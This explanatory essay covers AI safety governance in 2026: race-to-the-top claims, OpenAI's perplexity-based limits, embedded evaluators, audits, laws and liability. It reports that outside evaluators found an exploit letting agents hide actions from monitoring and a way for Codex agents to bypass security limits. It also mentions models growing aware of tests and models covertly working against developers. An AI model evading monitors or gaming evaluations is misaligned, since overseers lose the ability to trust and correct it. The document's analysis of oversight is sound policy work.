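Amodei relies here on the "race to the top", in which companies copy responsible practices to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody organises it. He says that a company "almost without fail" becomes more interested in a practice after several candidates cite it as their reason for turning the company down.

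Amodei is in a good position to know what recruits say, but he is defending his own company's strategy. Better evidence would be a list of practices with the date each company adopted them. Safety frameworks are the clearest example, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and then lawmakers took up the idea after Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's own review, the policy also pushed the company to build stronger safeguards. The review was less positive about the policy's other aims, since companies and governments had not been brought to agree on how dangerous particular models were, and government action had been slow.

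The example gives less support to the case for staying in front. When Anthropic published its framework, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model, so Anthropic's influence didn't depend on having the best one. Amodei accepts that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, a drawback that the benefit has to outweigh.

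A more recent case is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and later that month six companies signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps. Anthropic's example may have helped, but after the Hugging Face incident every company was under pressure to accept some outside scrutiny.

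Companies can copy bad examples too. Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic's February decision will leave other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety and will encourage those who want to go ahead regardless. OpenAI has a clause that lets it adjust its requirements when a rival is less careful. If several developers have similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

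### An argument that every company can use

Suppose four companies have equally capable models, any one of which would give a criminal all the help he needs. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the other three would remain. All four keep selling, and the criminal gets help that they could have prevented only by acting together.

This is why Mowshowitz fears "you should see one of the other guys" will become a universal excuse. A company can use it without lying, just by comparing itself with its worst competitor, and most executives probably believe their own company is among the more careful ones.

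The excuse that rivals are not waiting is better for some risks than for others. If a weakly protected rival model already gives attackers the same help, one more model of equal ability may add little to the risk of misuse. But each model that might act on its own is another system that could break into computers, however many such models already exist.

The leading company is least able to excuse a release by saying that its model adds nothing new, because nobody else yet offers what it is about to release. Anthropic wants to lead because leaders have more influence, but this excuse weakens as its lead grows. Its policy partly recognises the problem by committing it to delay some models when it has a significant lead.

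Anthropic has also made it harder internally to justify going ahead on the grounds that it adds little risk. When this is a major reason for a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust's members help choose the board and are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Since April, Anthropic has let the trust request outside reviews of these reports. Mowshowitz welcomes the approval requirement but wants it to apply to any substantial increase in capabilities. He also doubts the trust's strength because of its composition and Anthropic's past actions.

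The policy now mainly requires a "strong argument" that a model's risks are under control, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz asks whether people who trust Anthropic to do this would also trust OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. He acknowledges the objection that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it to extract whatever it wanted. He concludes that the rules need to be more concrete until somebody finds a judge both sides can trust.

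If a company wants its argument about rivals to be more than an excuse, it could name the rival model, show that the model offers the same dangerous help, and say what it would do if the rival withdrew it. It should also accept the same reasoning from a competitor. If Anthropic wouldn't accept "Anthropic is about to release something similar" as a reason for xAI to skip a safeguard, it shouldn't use the same argument about xAI.

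Anthropic's staff have defended the February change mainly by pointing to politics. Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". He also said the new commitments still have some force because outsiders can verify more of what the company reports. Hubinger said the old policy was meant to lead to regulation, which he had come to consider extremely unlikely. Karnofsky saw far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped.

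One commenter replied that developers help create political will, and that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to give up something important, it should have said so as loudly as it could. Another noted that Amodei and, through marriage, Karnofsky stood to become extremely rich when the company sold shares. Neither point shows that their reasoning is wrong, but the second is a good reason for someone without shares to check it.

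### What the later delay shows

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run on its own, nine months after arguing that a careful developer might make things worse by stopping alone. No law required the delay, and Amodei presented it as voluntary. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The two positions are compatible if the February argument is about long or open-ended pauses. A company with a lead of a few months can wait six weeks and stay ahead, and may think the added security is worth the delay. But the delay refutes the broader argument that any company that waits alone lets less careful rivals determine how AI develops. Anthropic evidently doesn't believe a six-week wait does that. When a company next says that competition leaves it no choice, people can reasonably ask why it can't wait six weeks.

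The delay may also show roughly how long Anthropic thinks a company can wait when its rivals do not. Anthropic waits 14 days before new models help with capabilities research, much less than the wait Amodei wants in law. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to investors' demands for quick releases. That is an inference, but it fits the theory that companies will accept small burdens alone and large ones only if their rivals bear them too. It would be more worrying if Amodei wanted the law to require less than Anthropic already does.

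In April Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is short for an "extended" pause, and the costs won't be clear until the model is finished. The pause in general releases has no end date, so it could become the stronger test. Habryka had also set up a prediction market on Hubinger's forecast that the company's commitments might one day force it to pause, and by April the market had fallen to about 0%. A voluntary delay doesn't vindicate the forecast, because Anthropic could have chosen not to delay.

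Because of that freedom, the delay is only limited evidence of what Anthropic will do in the future. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that Anthropic said in its filing for investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The wording may be legal caution, but investors and the public should both take it to mean that Anthropic hasn't promised to wait again, even though it has waited before.

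On 3 December it was too early to tell whether waiting alone backfires. The February argument would gain support if the other companies used Anthropic's six-week pause to pull ahead with weaker safeguards, and lose some if they adopted similar delays or if the order of the companies had hardly changed by the time Anthropic resumed.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

If the companies agreed on where to stop, none of them would have to wait alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such an agreement on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to build models beyond a certain level until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

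Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The calculation starts with the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

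OpenAI published scores for its own models, measured mainly on its internal code. The table converts them to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
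| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

The case for using perplexity is that it doesn't require anyone to guess the next danger. A threshold for weapons or hacking protects only against abilities that someone thought to test. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects more surprises. A limit on general strength would also cover unexpected abilities.

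Pachocki warns that AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to improve fast enough to keep up. He also expects models to become more aware that they are being tested. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

The measure's biggest weakness is that it can miss large improvements. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI's models improved enormously, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The other measurements that Pachocki wants alongside perplexity would have to detect such gains.

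Perplexity also has an unknown floor, because some text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest possible log-perplexity is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.69 has removed 44% of the removable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 15%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to large leaps in ability, so a limit that looks cautious could be set too late. Toby Ord, who studies trends in AI progress, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text.

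### What companies would need in order to trust one another

Companies can't keep to a shared limit unless they measure it the same way. Models divide text into tokens differently, which can change their error per token even when they predict equally well. Suppose two models each have a total error of 200 on the same passage. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other divides it into 200 and scores 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring error per byte instead, which would give both models the same score.

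Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies already divided text the same way, and Suleyman called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data a special case. An industry standard would need test text that no participant owns, since few companies would agree to stop based on results from a competitor's private code.

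Pachocki's limit would also change how companies might cheat. They would want to look less capable than they are, whereas on an ordinary benchmark they want a high score and may train on the questions. A company could submit an old version of a model, leave out training data that resembles the test, or put its effort into the later stages of training that perplexity doesn't measure. Someone independent would therefore have to choose the text, run the test and know about every large model in the company, including unreleased ones. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

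Inspectors need to detect cheating quickly as well as accurately. If they visit once a year, a cheat could gain a lead of many months before anyone notices, and honest companies would have good reason to leave the agreement. Evaluators who can monitor models during training could raise the alarm before a forbidden model is finished. Honest companies would then risk losing weeks rather than months, which Anthropic's delay suggests they can bear.

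The law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust rules, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Securities law can also slow disclosure. Several people urged Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores, but Mowshowitz thinks it may have to wait until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. The White House accord commits the companies to develop safety standards, and Altman wants that discussion to include perplexity. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that left would face criticism but no penalty.

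Pachocki gave no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal also doesn't settle how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. A vague milestone would bring back the problem of the "strong argument", because each company could decide that its own monitoring was good enough to proceed. For a new monitor, the companies could agree to have independent testers plant hidden misbehaviour in a model, and to require the monitor to catch a stated share of it before anyone goes past the limit.

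## Checking the company's decision from outside

A frontier developer decides which abilities count as dangerous, builds the safeguards, tests them and judges whether they are good enough. It also earns more if it decides they are, so even an honest company may judge its own work too kindly. Outsiders can check the decision by reading the company's reports, testing its models, working inside it as embedded evaluators or auditing it. A regulator may be able to block the release, and a court can order the company to pay damages if the release causes harm.

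### Reports and outside tests

Published reports give outsiders only a partial check on a company's decision, because the company writes them. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Readers can spot a vague promise or a contradiction, but they can't tell when a company has left out a bad result.

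An outside reviewer can sometimes check a company's decision. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the public was missing. METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

Outside testers work with the model itself and may find problems the company missed. But the company chooses the testers, how long they get and which version they see. Until recently, many testers received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also doesn't reveal a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring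 covers every internal use of a model, and Apollo points out that much of the risk depends on them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can examine both a model and the procedures around it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

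METR doesn't need permission to publish its findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. That is how readers know about the heavy redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

Excluding model architecture could be a problem, since a new design can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Mathur reports that Anthropic assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. METR may have to trust part of that assessment without being able to check it.

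Johnson writes that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, but according to NDTV only METR does. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is at an early stage of work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic also plans a middle level of access that would let evaluators see more than SecureBio does and publish without approval.

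OpenAI has kept only part of its promise to match Anthropic. In September Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers.
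- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", and that it may publicly explain the limits on its work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors contacted by an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can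 read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's commitment. He is right, since ordinary employees don't need a list to talk to their colleagues. Limiting whom the evaluators can talk to also weakens the check, because staff often know where the problems are.

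Outside evaluators can find serious flaws even with limited access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

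Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can warn the public, but Anthropic can still release the model or end the arrangement.

### Audits and the White House Accord

An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, so nobody can use it to stop a release.

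OpenAI has cited its embedded assessors as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors may well satisfy the Accord, even though they don't satisfy Altman's own pledge. A company can therefore comply with the Accord while giving outsiders much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

Audits also need a standard that the company didn't write. Without one, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework but has no basis for calling the framework too weak. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to. He adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the document a regulator receives may not be the one that guides the company.

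In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than 15 other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws.

### What the law requires before release

The laws in force mostly require developers to disclose what they have done. None of the laws in the table requires official approval before release.

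| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of a developer before release | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal and external assessment of safety | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model and its risk assessment | No, but the state can seek fines for violations |
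| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Disclose safety procedures and tests | Its purpose is transparency |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | For the most capable models: test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure them | Not in advance, but the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

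California's law also covers models that the public can't use. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports would help officials notice a problem like the Hugging Face break-in, but the law doesn't let them order a company to switch off a model.

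The EU has the strongest power of these because it can remove a model from the European market, but the Commission would first need to discover the problem.

The US government has also intervened without a law written for the purpose. In June, its use of export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Earlier, the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to an opinion piece in Westword. Officials can therefore already restrict a model, but companies are left guessing what would satisfy the government, which is a good argument for writing the conditions down.

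### Proposals for a power to block releases

In June, Amodei set out a detailed version of such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using the US aviation regulator as his model. Developers would have to submit models above a set amount of computing power to qualified outside testers, who would examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. The tester could be a public agency or a private firm that the government licenses and inspects.

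His November principles extend control to earlier stages. Companies would have to assess their alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block those steps too. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

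A fixed wait is easy to enforce because nobody has to agree on whether the model is safe. But its value depends on what people learn during that time. A company could also evade it by splitting one large advance into several smaller ones and claiming that none was significant. Amodei would add capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power available for AI research, because thresholds reward companies for building safer technology.

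An unsigned document from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), gives the government a larger role. Federal agencies, including the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months and set the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and health officials' biosafety levels for laboratories.

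The framework would also station federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a model is being built but stay out of content moderation and business decisions. This addresses the problem of companies choosing their own assessors better than Amodei's licensed private testers would. The framework is weaker at compelling companies to act. It includes a promise of clear consequences, but the liability and penalties it describes apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and it does not explicitly let examiners block a public release. It also has no waiting period and no hazard level for automated research.

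The comparison with nuclear sites is also limited because nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is nearly as precisely as an inspector can measure the radioactive material in a building. The agencies would therefore have the same trouble with vague thresholds that companies have had.

Other proposals go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released and make executives certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders wants companies to suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and that he wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

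Any of these would have to get past President Trump, who has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats from January. If all of them backed a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, have better prospects. Americans are therefore more likely to get better information about releases soon than a regulator that can stop a release.

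### Liability after harm

Unlike an evaluator, a court can force a company to hand over internal documents, make its executives testify under oath, and order it to pay damages. But courts usually act after the harm has happened.

California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these allegations, but a trial could reveal more about how OpenAI made its decisions than any voluntary report has.

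Private victims may find it harder to win. They generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Someone hurt in a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and if the attacker used several, each developer can blame the others.

The limit on what a company can pay matters most for the largest disasters. Suppose a release adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion, an expected harm of $5 billion. A company worth $1 trillion would expect to pay at most $1 billion. If victims could prove fault only half the time, that expected payment would fall to $500 million. The company would then have a financial reason to spend only up to $500 million on prevention, even though spending up to $5 billion could be worthwhile for society.

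Amodei thinks obeying an AI law should not shield a careless company. This matters because such a law may be out of date within months. If compliance were a complete defence, a company that knew of a new danger would have less reason to go beyond the rules.

### Objections to stronger checks

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks, like Tech Trenches, that Amodei's rules would favour established developers. He also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This complaint is unfair to the earlier proposal, which limits the blocking power to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though Amodei doesn't explain in it how that protection would work. A law could require the regulator to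 publish its reasons and let companies appeal quickly to a court.

Evaluators' dependence on the developers is a more immediate problem. According to NDTV, experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings, and so does a non-profit that needs continued access for its research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which also has a business partnership with Anthropic, will need to show how it meets these conditions. Governments could reduce this dependence by collecting a fee from every frontier developer and assigning the evaluators themselves.

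Companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals or give thieves another way in. The second danger is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key only gave access to public models. OpenAI kept the devices from its summer pilot on its premises, which seems a reasonable condition for deep access. Restricting conversations with staff is harder to justify on these grounds.

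A review also takes time. Amodei complains that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then. A law could let a release go ahead unless the regulator objects within, say, 60 days. But an agency with too few experts could miss the deadline and let through a model it hadn't understood. The rule would therefore work only if the agency could extend the review for a stated reason.

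The objection about China depends partly on how much a wait would slow US developers. Suppose a US developer finishes a frontier model every 120 days and must wait 75 days before using each one for research. If the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one, the company does in 75 days what would otherwise have taken 62.5, and so loses 12.5 days per model, or about 38 days a year. Chinese developers who were six months behind and never waited would need almost five years to catch up from this delay alone. But if each new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be about 112 days a year, and they would catch up in around 20 months. The wait therefore causes little delay while AI helps researchers only modestly, but much more when AI is dramatically speeding up its own development, which is also when the case for human scrutiny is strongest.

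Moving fast doesn't preserve a lead if China can steal the results. In December the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, neither company meets the level RAND designed to stop routine operations by leading state hackers, and requiring companies to improve security before training would help protect the American lead. Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers without speeding up American ones.

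Other critics think the proposals would do too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). With a ban, nobody would have to judge each safeguard, but somebody would still need much the same access and tests to decide which models are too powerful.

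### A checklist, applied to Anthropic's paused releases

The questions below apply to any company that says whether its safeguards are good enough. The answers are about Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models, as it stood on 4 December 2026.

| Question | Anthropic's pause |
|---|---|
| Which harm are the safeguards meant to stop? | Misuse by customers. Amodei doesn't say whether the weakness concerns weapons, cyberattacks or something else. |
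| Which models and which stage does the decision cover? | General release of "new frontier models", which he doesn't name. Existing products stay on sale. |
| What standard must the safeguards meet? | The one Anthropic believes more capable models require. He gives no figure. |
| What did the tests find? | The classifiers fell short. He doesn't say by how much or against which attacks. |
| Who outside the company has seen the evidence? | He names no outsider who checked the classifiers. METR has broad access and could ask. |
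| Can those outsiders publish if they disagree? | METR can, subject to redactions. SecureBio needs approval. |
| Would the safeguards still help if someone stole the weights? | No, and Anthropic's security reportedly falls short of what would stop state hackers. |
| What would change the decision? | Better classifiers. There is no date and no published test. |
| Who can overrule the company? | In the US, no regulator has a dedicated power to do so. The European Commission could restrict a model in the EU after release. |
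| Who pays if the company is wrong? | Anthropic might, if victims can prove carelessness and trace the harm to its model. |

This evidence suggests that outsiders can't verify much. Tech Trenches also complains that they can't verify the original and new start dates for pretraining. METR's staff may be able to confirm both dates from internal records, and that confirmation would be simple and useful for an embedded evaluator to publish.

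The missing answers do less harm while the models stay unreleased. A company that admits its safeguards are too weak and holds back a product gives up sales. If it has exaggerated the weakness, customers lose some benefits but nobody faces a new danger. The burden of proof should be much heavier when Anthropic says the classifiers are ready. It should then publish the standard they had to meet and the results of running the same attacks on the old and new versions. It should also let METR say, without approval, whether METR saw the full results and agrees with the decision.
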